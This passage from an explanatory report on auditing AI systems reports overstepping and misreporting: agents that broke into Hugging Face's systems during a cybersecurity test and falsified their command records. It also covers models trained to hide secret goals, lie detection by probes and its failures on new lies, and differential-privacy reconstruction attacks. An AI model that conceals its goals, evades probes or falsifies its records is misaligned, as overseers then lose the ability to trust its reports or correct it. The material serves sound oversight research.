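When the audited models were instructed not to deny having a goal, three answers were enough in 38 percent of cases and 20 answers in 80 percent. Under that instruction, an average of 22 percent of the answers admitted the trait. If every model had that same rate, the formula for repeated attempts would predict at least one admission 53 percent of the time in three answers and 99 percent of the time in 20. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between models, since some admit their trait often and others hardly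 ever. The auditor may also have overlooked some admissions.

Prasanna and colleagues tested a way to reduce the number of answers an auditor needs. They trained copies of the original Llama model, which has no hidden trait, to imitate each AuditBench model's answers to ordinary chat questions. This is called distillation, and the trained copies are called students. The students picked up the trait more readily than the habit of concealing it, so an auditor could identify the trait from fewer answers. The table also shows how often the auditor reported a hidden trait in the original Llama model.

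| Instruction to the audited model | Trait found in AuditBench models, 3 answers | Trait found in students, 3 answers | Trait reported in a model without one, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| "Honesty" | 21% | 61% | 51% |
| Must not deny having a goal | 38% | 78% | 92% |

The students' lead shrinks as the auditor reads more answers. With 20 answers under the strictest instruction, the students scored 87 percent and the AuditBench models 80 percent. With 50, the auditor identified the trait exactly more often from the AuditBench models (62 percent) than from the students (49 percent). For example, it could tell from a student's answers that the student favored animal welfare, but it often missed that the model withheld information from people who might harm animals.

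Distillation doesn't save queries overall, because the training used 32,000 answers from each AuditBench model, along with the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at every step. Its advantage is that the questions are harmless, so a model is less likely to refuse them. Prasanna and colleagues chose the stage of training at which each student admitted its trait most often, which required knowing the trait. A real auditor wouldn't know it and would have to examine every stage.

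The method worked poorly when the student was a smaller Llama model. It also worked poorly on a second group of AuditBench models, whose developers had used a different training method to suppress admissions. These models admitted their traits in only 0.3 percent of answers under the strictest instruction, and their students did so in 7 percent. Natural language autoencoders applied to hidden states named the trait in only 5 to 6 percent of cases, versus 32 to 41 percent for the first group. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the second training method left these models with less usable information about their own traits, though they can't rule out that it only made the models better at concealment.

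### False alarms

The last column of the table shows a serious problem for an auditor. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden trait. Under the strictest instruction, the auditor would also report a hidden trait in about 83 of the 90 ordinary models, so the overseer would learn almost nothing just from the fact that it reported one.

The instruction to the audited model causes many of these false alarms. A model that isn't allowed to deny having a goal has to make one up, and the original Llama model typically claimed that it was trying to maximize user engagement. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error, because the model tends to make up the same kind of goal each time. But the auditor reported a trait in nearly half the cases even with the neutral instruction.

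Searching for one particular trait is much less likely to produce a false positive than asking whether a model has any secret. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on the answers of a model with no hidden trait and checked the student's answers against each of the 14 traits. For 12 of them, at most 1.5 percent of the answers matched, even under the strictest instruction. The exceptions were trying to make users emotionally attached and self-promotion, both of which resemble the goals that ordinary models make up. Each matched 16.5 percent of the answers, compared with 97 to 100 percent for students of the models that had those traits.

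## When more queries can replace access to a model's internals

An auditor who can't see a model's hidden states may still be able to ask it more questions. Whether the extra queries make up for the missing access depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and reading outputs. *Gray-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its probabilities or some of its hidden states. *White-box* access covers all the hidden states and the parameters. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, and they rarely get it more than a few weeks before a model's launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that sampling alone can't efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so the results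 depend on how the auditor queries the model.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. They varied the number of queries, the depth of access and the size of the auditor's probe, which they call compute. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a property to audit, and collect models or answers for which the researchers already know the truth.
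2. Choose a combination of resources, such as 100 queries, no hidden states and a probe with 2,000 parameters.
3. Train a probe with only those resources and score it on cases it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for every combination, with 64 runs each to average out chance.
5. Connect the combinations that reach the same score.

The result is a *level curve*, which connects the combinations of queries and access that produce the same score. If one curve includes both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, deep access", an auditor can substitute one for the other, and the curve shows how many more queries are needed to make up for less access. If the score stays the same however much access the auditor has, more access doesn't help with that task.

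### A gap between two groups

In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate how much a model's average prediction differs between two groups. For example, if a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, with 865 parameters each, on artificial data and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. The auditor got 4, 10, 50 or 100 answers from each model, half of them for each group.

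Increasing the number of queries reduced error much more than increasing access to the model. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Adding the model's raw score and all three of its hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The reason is that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose the auditor simply subtracts one group's share of positive answers from the other's, and about half the answers are positive. Each share comes from n/2 answers, so its variance is 0.25 / (n/2), or 1/(2n). The variances of the two shares add up to 1/n, which gives

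**typical error ≈ 1 / √n**

This is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. The auditor can use hidden states to see how the model reached the answers already collected, but not to get its answers about people the auditor hasn't asked about.

A larger probe also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but part of this reduction comes from the experiment's design. With 100 queries, the probe had 5,450 input numbers, and the smallest probes had room for only one or two artificial neurons per layer. An auditor who simply subtracts one average from another doesn't need a probe.

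Control over how test cases are generated can reduce an auditor's work, even without access to the model's hidden states. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyzes audits in which the model's owner evaluates a whole sample and the auditor checks the result. To detect a discrepancy of size g, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² records from the real population, but has to run the model on only about 1/g of them. The paper proves that, for some ranges of values, fewer records are not enough. If the records instead come from a generator, a program that turns random numbers into test cases, and the auditor can choose those numbers, about 1/g calls to the generator are enough. For g = 0.01, that means about 100 calls instead of 10,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

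### Answers that belong to a different input

More queries did not help in part of the second experiment. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 more small classifiers to simulate a developer who receives a query about one input but secretly runs the model on another and reports that result. They chose a substitute as close as possible to the original input for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The auditor had to decide whether each answer was honest.

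When the auditor saw only the yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at chance, about 0.50, for every number of queries and every size of probe. One model could answer "yes" honestly and another falsely, so the answer alone is no evidence of whether the model is honest. Its likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the refusals of models trained to keep a secret.

More access to the model improved the auditor's results. Averaged over the different numbers of queries and probe sizes, the AUROC rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw score. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, the layer closest to the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer closest to the input retains information about the input that later layers lose, so it can reveal a mismatch with the query. With this access, more queries also helped, but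 the gains leveled off after about 100 queries per model.

These queries were used to train the probe, not to question the model under audit. There were about 105,000 of them, 100 for each of about 1,050 training models, and each had one honest and one false answer. The probe then classified single answers from models that were not in its training set. An auditor who put many queries to the same model and looked for contradictions might do better than chance even without access to its internals, but the experiment didn't test this. Goyal and colleagues point out that detecting a false prediction would mean learning the target model itself. That may be feasible for a classifier with five inputs, but it is far harder for a language model.

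The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues picked the closest input with the opposite prediction and did not match the confidence. The substitutes lay near the model's boundary between yes and no, so their raw scores were close to zero, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone. An auditor with a copy of the parameters would not need a probe either, because it could run the model on the original query and compare the results.

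### Lies in four language models

The third experiment used four open language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine. A reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers that question correctly.

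Goyal and colleagues trained probes on 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts per model. The probes received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction. At the next level of access, they also received eight numbers that summarize the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and after that up to six hidden layers, starting near the output. The average AUROC for the four models, with the largest probe, was:

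| What the auditor saw | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Text and probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

An auditor can make up for missing probabilities by collecting more transcripts. Reaching a score of about 0.85 takes 560 transcripts with the probabilities, or 1,800 with the text alone. More transcripts don't replace access to the first hidden layer, at least up to 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, the auditor scores 0.92 from 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers.

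Goyal and colleagues emphasize that each layer after the first adds little to the score, at most 0.01 on average. But an auditor with six layers needs only 560 transcripts to match the score that an auditor with one layer gets from 3,000, because even a small improvement near the top of the scale takes many more transcripts.

The averages hide large differences between the models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
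|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Mistral, more transcripts can replace access to the hidden layer, and for Gemma the two are practically equal. For Qwen, transcripts are much less effective than the hidden layer. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another, and an auditor can't tell in advance which kind of model it has.

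With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger hardly helped, adding at most 0.035 to the average score. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best probe in almost every case. Running all the transcripts through the four models to collect their hidden states took only 2.4 hours of GPU time, so computing power is unlikely to limit such an audit.

### Why the exchange rates are uncertain

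Goyal and colleagues call their scores lower bounds, because another method might achieve more with the same resources. The bound is probably loosest for text. Their probe received only a compressed count of the tokens in the question and the reply, and the test statements were new to it, so it had no information that Bishkek is a city. An auditor could look that up in an atlas and immediately catch a lie about it. The advantage of access to hidden layers could shrink or disappear for lies that anyone can check, but it matters more for facts that only the model could supply.

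The transcripts also covered relatively few statements, about 450 per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. Well before the total reached 3,000, new transcripts mostly repeated statements the probe had already been given. Three thousand transcripts about different statements might therefore have closed more of the gap.

Every transcript also needs a label, and labeling requires knowing the answers beforehand, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues' probe. An auditor looking for an unknown secret therefore can't use a large query budget to produce labeled training data.

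The first two experiments have a different weakness, in that their models were small. The largest probes had 100,000 to 200,000 parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the classifiers they examined. For language models, the probes had at most 30,000 parameters, while the models had up to 72 billion. The explanation for the first experiment should carry over to large models, since averaging outputs works the same way at any model size. It is much less certain that the gains would still level off at 100 queries.

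### New kinds of lie

All the lies in the training data came from models instructed to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes, without retraining, on three other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong option when the user states a harmful purpose | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | – |
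| Denying knowledge when the user states a harmful purpose | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | – |
| The same, compared only with honest denials | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | – |
| Misdescribing its own character | 0.81 | – | – | 0.79 |

The third row matters most to an overseer trying to find out what a model knows. Every reply in it denies knowing the answer, and the probe has to separate models that are hiding the answer from models that don't have it. Even with six hidden layers and 3,000 training transcripts, the probe scored only 0.62 to 0.69. Qwen's higher score in the second row is probably due largely to wording, because many of the honest replies there simply say "yes".

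An ordinary query worked better in these cases. Liars' Bench established what each model knew by asking for the answer in a neutral setting, without the harmful purpose. An auditor could have asked the same black-box questions that produced the labels for these lies. Such questions would fail with a model trained to hide the answer from everyone, like the models that Cywiński and colleagues built.

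More training data sometimes made the probes worse at detecting new lies. With all six hidden layers, the average score was 0.695 after training on 100 transcripts, 0.701 after 300 and 0.668 after 3,000. The effect varied widely. Averaged over the levels with hidden layers, more data lowered Mistral's score on wrong options by 0.16 but raised Gemma's score on self-descriptions by 0.07. For probes without hidden layers, more data helped slightly on average.

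Goyal and colleagues think the probes with hidden layers became too specialized. They had collected the hidden states with the instruction to deceive still in place, so a probe may have learned to recognize traces of that instruction instead of signs of lying in general. In line with this, Llama's score dropped least for lies about its own character, where the hidden instructions could also tell the model to lie. Neither more queries of one kind nor deeper access can therefore replace examples of the lies an auditor will meet.

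### An inquiry without queries to the main model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues cite the outside inquiry into the break-in as an example of how limited an auditor's authority can be, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the inquiry's terms. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, working on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms.

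The researchers could not query the main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Instead, the team received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also used about $400,000 in free credits for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze this material.

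More data improved the inquiry considerably. The researchers first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated to contain roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a much fuller set, and they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen agent messages to an agent in it. They also discovered that agents had falsified the record of some commands, with clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts.

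But the transcripts recorded only what the agents had done. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, and finding out would require testing the model in new situations. The computing budget also had a weakness, because GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack and METR could not rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

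Some auditors now get much deeper access. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators like these with a larger group of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. The Hugging Face inquiry shows why independence is a concern. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

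## Answers blurred on purpose: differential privacy

A curator can add random noise to every answer to keep anyone from learning about individuals, as the Census Bureau did for the 2020 census. Whether the noise stops an overseer depends on how many queries the overseer can make and whether the curator draws new noise each time.

### Noise on a single count

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006, is the standard way to measure this protection. Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, give the definition in this form. A randomized method of answering, M, is differentially private if

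**P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S)**

for every set S of possible answers and every pair of datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the curator chooses. With an epsilon of 0.1, changing one record can make an answer at most 1.105 times as likely. If an overseer thinks a person is equally likely to have a disease or not, one answer can raise its confidence to at most 52.5 percent.

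For a count, the curator can use the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds a random error x drawn with the probability density

**(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)**

Small errors are the most likely, and each increase of 1 in the size of an error makes it less likely by a factor of e^ε. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1. The health insurer's true count of employees with lupus is 417 or 418, depending on one person. An answer of 430 requires an error of 13 if the count is 417 and 12 if it is 418. With ε = 0.1, the error of 12 is 1.105 times as likely as the error of 13. No answer is more than 1.105 times as likely under one count as under the other.

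The error has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. The error doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the noise barely affects a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 10 useless.

### Asking the same question again

If the insurer draws new noise every time someone repeats the question, averaging q answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √q. With 800 answers, it falls from 14 to 0.5, and an overseer who checks whether the average is above 417.5 gets the employee's status right 84 percent of the time. With 3,200 answers, this rises to 98 percent. Taking the median instead would require only about half as many answers for the same accuracy.

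The guarantee weakens as answers accumulate, because the epsilons of separate answers add up. For 800 answers at an epsilon of 0.1 each, the total is 80. The guarantee is then only that one person's record won't make the answers more than e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34, times as likely, which gives no one any real protection.

The curator can prevent this by capping the number of queries. A total epsilon of 1 allows ten answers at 0.1 each. The cap has to cover everyone who might share answers, since ten overseers with ten queries each could pool a hundred answers.

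A curator who wants to answer more queries can make each answer noisier. If T queries share a total epsilon of 1 equally, each gets an epsilon of 1/T, and the noise grows in proportion to T. A slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the formula, lets the noise grow only with √T. The limit can then fail with a probability of roughly δ. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise for a total epsilon of 1.

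| Queries | Noise with δ = 0 | Noise with δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 17 |
| 100 | 141 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 530 |

The curator can also give the same noisy answer whenever a question recurs, as Diffix does. A repeated answer reveals nothing new, so it uses up no epsilon. But the overseer can get the same count in pieces, for example by adding the employees with lupus born before 1980 to those born later, and then splitting the staff in some other way. Each split adds two new errors, and their sum has a standard deviation of 20. Averaging 1,600 splits reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. Repeating the noise therefore quadruples the number of queries the attack needs, from 800 to 3,200, but doesn't stop it.

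Averaging works only on errors that vary. If every answer has a fixed bias b and fresh noise with standard deviation σ, the typical error after q queries is

**√(b² + σ²/q)**

With a bias of b = 3 and fresh noise of standard deviation σ = 14, the root-mean-square error is about 14.3 after one query and 3.04 after 800, and it never falls below 3. The overseer can average out fresh noise with more queries, but no number of repetitions removes the bias. The overseer also gets no warning of the bias, because the average settles steadily on the wrong value. In a language model, sampling randomness is like fresh noise, while a learned false answer is a bias.

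### How many queries a curator can answer

Dinur and Nissim's 2003 paper contains a defense as well as the attacks. For a table of random bits, they proved that a curator who answers at most T queries can protect the individual bits by adding noise of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. When T is close to n, the number of records, the noise is about √n, roughly the level at which the attacks on noisy counts stop working. For 100 queries about 10,000 records, the noise is only about 10. An overseer studying the wider population would hardly notice this noise, because random sampling already shifts a typical count by about 50.

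Even very rough answers can't continue forever. Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2018), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, consider n people with d yes-or-no attributes each. The curator reports what share of the people has each attribute, and every answer may be off by as much as a third. Their proof borrows a method for catching film pirates:

1. A distributor hides a different string of bits in each customer's copy of a film. Several customers may combine their copies into a pirate copy, but wherever all their strings have the same bit, the pirate copy has that bit too. If the strings are long enough and well designed, the distributor can trace the pirate copy to at least one of these customers and almost never accuses anyone else.
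2. Now treat each string as one person's record. If everyone has an attribute, the true share is 1, so the curator's answer is at least 2/3 and rounds to 1. If nobody has it, the answer rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore form a valid pirate copy.
3. The tracing method, applied to these answers, names someone in the dataset.
4. Replace that person's record with another. If the answers were differentially private, the method would still name that person almost as often. But the person is now innocent, and the method almost never names an innocent person. The answers were therefore not private.

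The best strings are about n² long, ignoring logarithmic factors. A curator with 10,000 records therefore can't privately answer more than about 100 million such questions. With that many questions, noise of √T reaches 10,000, the size of the whole dataset, so adding independent noise to each answer is close to the best any curator can do for these questions.

The limit is much higher when records have few attributes, because a curator can then coordinate the noise across queries. If each answer may be off by a share α of the records, the number of records needed is about

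**√d × log(number of queries) / α²**

Going from a million queries to a trillion only doubles the number of records needed. Bun and colleagues proved that for some sets of queries, no private method can do much better. Without privacy, the factor of √d disappears, where d is the number of attributes, so protecting data with 100 attributes takes about ten times as many records.

### Noise fitted to the actual data

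The Laplace mechanism has to hide the largest effect one record could have in any dataset, so it can add more noise than the actual data require. *Individual differential privacy* is a looser definition that requires hiding only the differences between the actual dataset and those one record away from it. Protivash and colleagues report that a group of economists and statisticians who wanted the Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy thought such methods might be sensible.

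Protivash and colleagues reconstructed whole datasets under the looser definition, no matter how small epsilon was. Their attack uses questions such as "Do more than b employees have lupus?", which the curator answers with 1 for yes or 0 for no. The method adds noise only when changing one record could change the answer, which happens when the true count is b or b + 1. An overseer who gets noisy answers at b = 417 and b = 418, and exact answers everywhere else, therefore knows that the count is 418.

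Exact answers also help, because they show whether the count is above or below b. An overseer can find a count among 10,000 people in about 14 queries by halving the range each time. Adding noise to every answer doesn't fix the problem, since the amount of noise still depends on the data. An auditor who hears that a system has a very small epsilon should therefore ask which definition the developer used.

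### Models trained with noise

Developers can also add noise while they train a model. At each step, they compute how every example in a batch would change the parameters. They cap the size of each contribution and add random noise to the total, so no single example can influence the result much.

The guarantee then covers the finished parameters. The model calculates all its answers, probabilities and hidden states from them, so an overseer can send a billion prompts without using up any more epsilon. Reading the hidden states or the parameters directly doesn't get around the limit either. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticizes this as a mismatch, because the noise protects against someone who holds the parameters, while a deployed model exposes only its outputs.

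Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, proved how many queries an attacker needs to reconstruct a training record. A "query" in their theorem is a complete new model, not a prompt, and the developer trains each one on the same data with fresh noise. The attacker sees each model's parameters and already knows every training record except one.

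Let L be the largest possible distance between two records. To keep the average squared error at or below β² whatever the missing record is, the attacker needs

**number of models ≥ ln(L² / (8β²)) / ln((e^ε + 1) / (2(1 − δ)))**

The proof takes the two possible records that are farthest apart. Differential privacy forces the models trained with one record to overlap with those trained with the other by at least 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). An attacker can't tell the two records apart within the overlap. Each further model can shrink the overlap by at most the same factor.

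For a yes-or-no secret, L is 1 and β² is the chance of a wrong guess. We can also calculate the exact minimum. Mukherjee and Lokam note that no differentially private method reveals more than a simple one that reports the secret correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise. The best attack on that simple method is a majority vote over its reports. The table assumes that δ is zero and that both values of the secret are equally likely at the start.

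| Epsilon | Highest chance of being right from one model | Models needed for 95%, by the theorem | Models needed for 95%, exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | at least 18 | about 1,080 |
| 1 | 73.1% | at least 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 88.1% | at least 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 99.97% | at least 1 | 1 |

Mukherjee and Lokam describe their bound as optimal up to a constant factor, but for an epsilon of 0.1 that factor is about 60. Their theorem is more general than the majority vote because it also covers records such as images or texts. Developers rarely train a large model several times on the same data, so an overseer usually gets one query in this sense, however many prompts it sends.

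An epsilon of 2 protects a yes-or-no secret weakly but a secret with many possible values well. If a record contains one of 10 million equally likely phone numbers, an attacker with one model can recover the number with probability at most e²/10,000,000 (about 7.4 in 10 million) plus δ.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest open language model trained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The table compares the model's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

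| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

The gap is widest for trivia, where VaultGemma scores 72 percent lower than Gemma 3, and only 6 percent for questions about social situations. We would expect this if the noise mainly erases specific details, though Gemma 3's newer design may also contribute. Google says VaultGemma is as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

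Google also ran the usual extraction test, with 50-token endings, on about a million passages from the training data. It found no memorized passages, even counting near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorized some.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The guarantee for a single sequence is a little weaker than that, because an epsilon of 2 still allows an answer to be 7.4 times as likely with the sequence as without it. Repetition weakens it quickly, because the guarantee treats each copy separately and some documents could appear up to seven times in the training data. For a phone number in seven sequences, the epsilons add up to 14, and the limit rises from 7.4 in 10 million to about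 12 percent.

VaultGemma's δ is also high for a dataset of this size. A curator who published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so researchers usually want δ to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and its δ is slightly larger than one divided by that number of sequences. Nothing suggests that the training method leaks whole sequences this way, but the stated guarantee doesn't rule it out.

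### Wrong answers in place of missing facts

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and measured what share of their claims the real Wikipedia article supported. On 231 science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent and Gemma 3 scored 50.4 percent. GPT-2 XL, which predates those articles, scored 39.1 percent. VaultGemma had probably trained on them but apparently gained little from it. It gained more on articles about AI, where it scored 43.2 percent and GPT-2 XL scored 27.7 percent. A language model checked the claims, and in a separate comparison its judgments often differed from those of human raters.

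Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models made false statements in place of rare facts, which the researchers had expected the models to leave out. In fine-tuning experiments, the models tended to repeat the same false statements. The developer draws the random noise only once, during training, and its effects stay in the parameters, so an overseer who repeats a prompt faces a bias that averaging the answers won't remove.

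How often a fact must appear before a private model learns it depends heavily on the training setup. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, over 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned no facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. VaultGemma has a much smaller epsilon and still answers some trivia questions. One likely reason is that its developers used about 518,000 sequences per training step, which makes the noise small compared with what the sequences have in common.

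The loss of quality also varies between models. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models with noise and tested how well the models could tell whether one sentence follows from another. With an epsilon of 3, Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 80 to 46 percent, while Gemma 2 2B's fell only from 87 to 79. Raising epsilon to 8 recovered about two points for Llama and less than one for Gemma.

### What counts as reconstruction

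As in the census dispute, a reconstruction should count only if it beats the best guess made without the answers. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan, Nissim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule can fail. Suppose every large image collection contains the *Mona Lisa*. Guessing that painting would always succeed, so no attack on an image model could beat the guess, even one that recovered a private photo of an ordinary citizen.

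Cohen and colleagues instead compare each attack with itself. The attacker studies a model and produces an output z. They then check z against the real training data and against a fresh dataset of the same kind. A training method is *Narcissus-resilient*, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection, if for every attacker

**P(z matches the real data) ≤ e^ε × P(z matches the fresh data) + δ**

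The private photo counts and the *Mona Lisa* doesn't, because the photo matches only the real dataset while the *Mona Lisa* matches both. Cohen and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of this definition.

Cohen and colleagues propose a test for an overseer who has only one finished model and one dataset, and so can't calculate these probabilities. A text counts as extracted if a short program can produce it with the model's help, but no short program can produce it without the model. If the shortest program that prints a passage on its own takes 1,000 bits, and a prompt with a few instructions takes 200, the quality of the extraction is 1 − 200/1,000, or 0.8. A prompt that already contains most of the passage would score close to zero.

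In general, nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program. An overseer can try several compression methods, but all of them may miss a pattern. The test also counts some uninteresting cases, such as a chatbot that prints the Bible on request, even though the Bible probably appears in many training documents. Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest counting only texts that appear at most a few times in the training data.

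The proof that Narcissus resilience prevents extraction doesn't cover attackers who use the training data to choose their prompts, as a regulator could after obtaining the data from a developer. Differential privacy is stricter, because its limit on each record's influence holds even if the regulator has all the data.

### The cost to an honest auditor

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever their reasons. Suppose a developer unlawfully trained a model on a patient's medical record, which fills one sequence, and a regulator tries to prove it from the model. If ε is 2 and the regulator starts at even odds, it can reach at most 88 percent confidence, apart from the small allowance for δ. The noise added for the patient's privacy therefore also shields the developer. To settle the matter, the regulator would have to inspect the training data or the developer's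 records of the training run.

An auditor can still test whether the guarantee is true if the developer cooperates before training. The developer could write 1,000 harmless test sequences, toss a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data, and keep the results secret. If epsilon is 2, the auditor should guess at most 881 tosses correctly on average. If the auditor gets 950 right, the developer's claim is almost certainly false.

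Differential privacy still allows an overseer to learn facts about groups. A *data protection reader* gives the example of a medical database showing that smoking causes cancer. That conclusion hardly depends on whether any particular smoker is in the data, so differential privacy doesn't hide it. Similarly, an overseer could find out that a model has learned to treat loan applicants from one district worse than others, provided enough records show the pattern.

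A long text can count as a group too. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, or roughly 65 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At an epsilon of 2 per sequence, the total for the book is 130, which is too high to provide any limit in practice. VaultGemma's guarantee would therefore stop a publisher from proving that a single page was in the training data, but not that the whole novel was.

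## Answers prepared for the audit

Differential privacy adds noise to answers in the same way regardless of who asks or what the truth is. A company under audit could instead choose answers that lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. To see how much harder this makes the audit, we first need to know how many queries an audit takes when the company answers honestly.

### Testing one claim when the answers are honest

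Auditors often want to test a single claim, such as that a model never gives out phone numbers. Suppose the claim is false for a fraction f of all queries, and the auditor picks queries at random. The auditor then needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) queries, or about 3/f when f is small, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. This is the same formula as for repeated attempts to extract a passage. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the model, whereas the number needed to rebuild a dataset grows with the size of the dataset.

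*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses random testing as a baseline for checking whether a model's decisions depend on one attribute. The auditor submits pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and looks for a pair with different decisions. For the largest decision tree trained on a credit dataset, random testing took 905 queries on average. When each answer also included the path through the tree that led to the decision, 54 queries were enough.

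When a fault shows in only a fraction r of the answers it affects, f × r replaces f in the formula. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this in *IMMACULATE* to providers that charge for one language model but secretly run a smaller one, or run the right one at lower numerical precision. They assume that a dishonest provider does this on at least 10 percent of requests, since cheating less often would save little money. If the auditor's check catches 1 percent of the affected answers, f × r is 0.001 and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, however many requests the provider handles.

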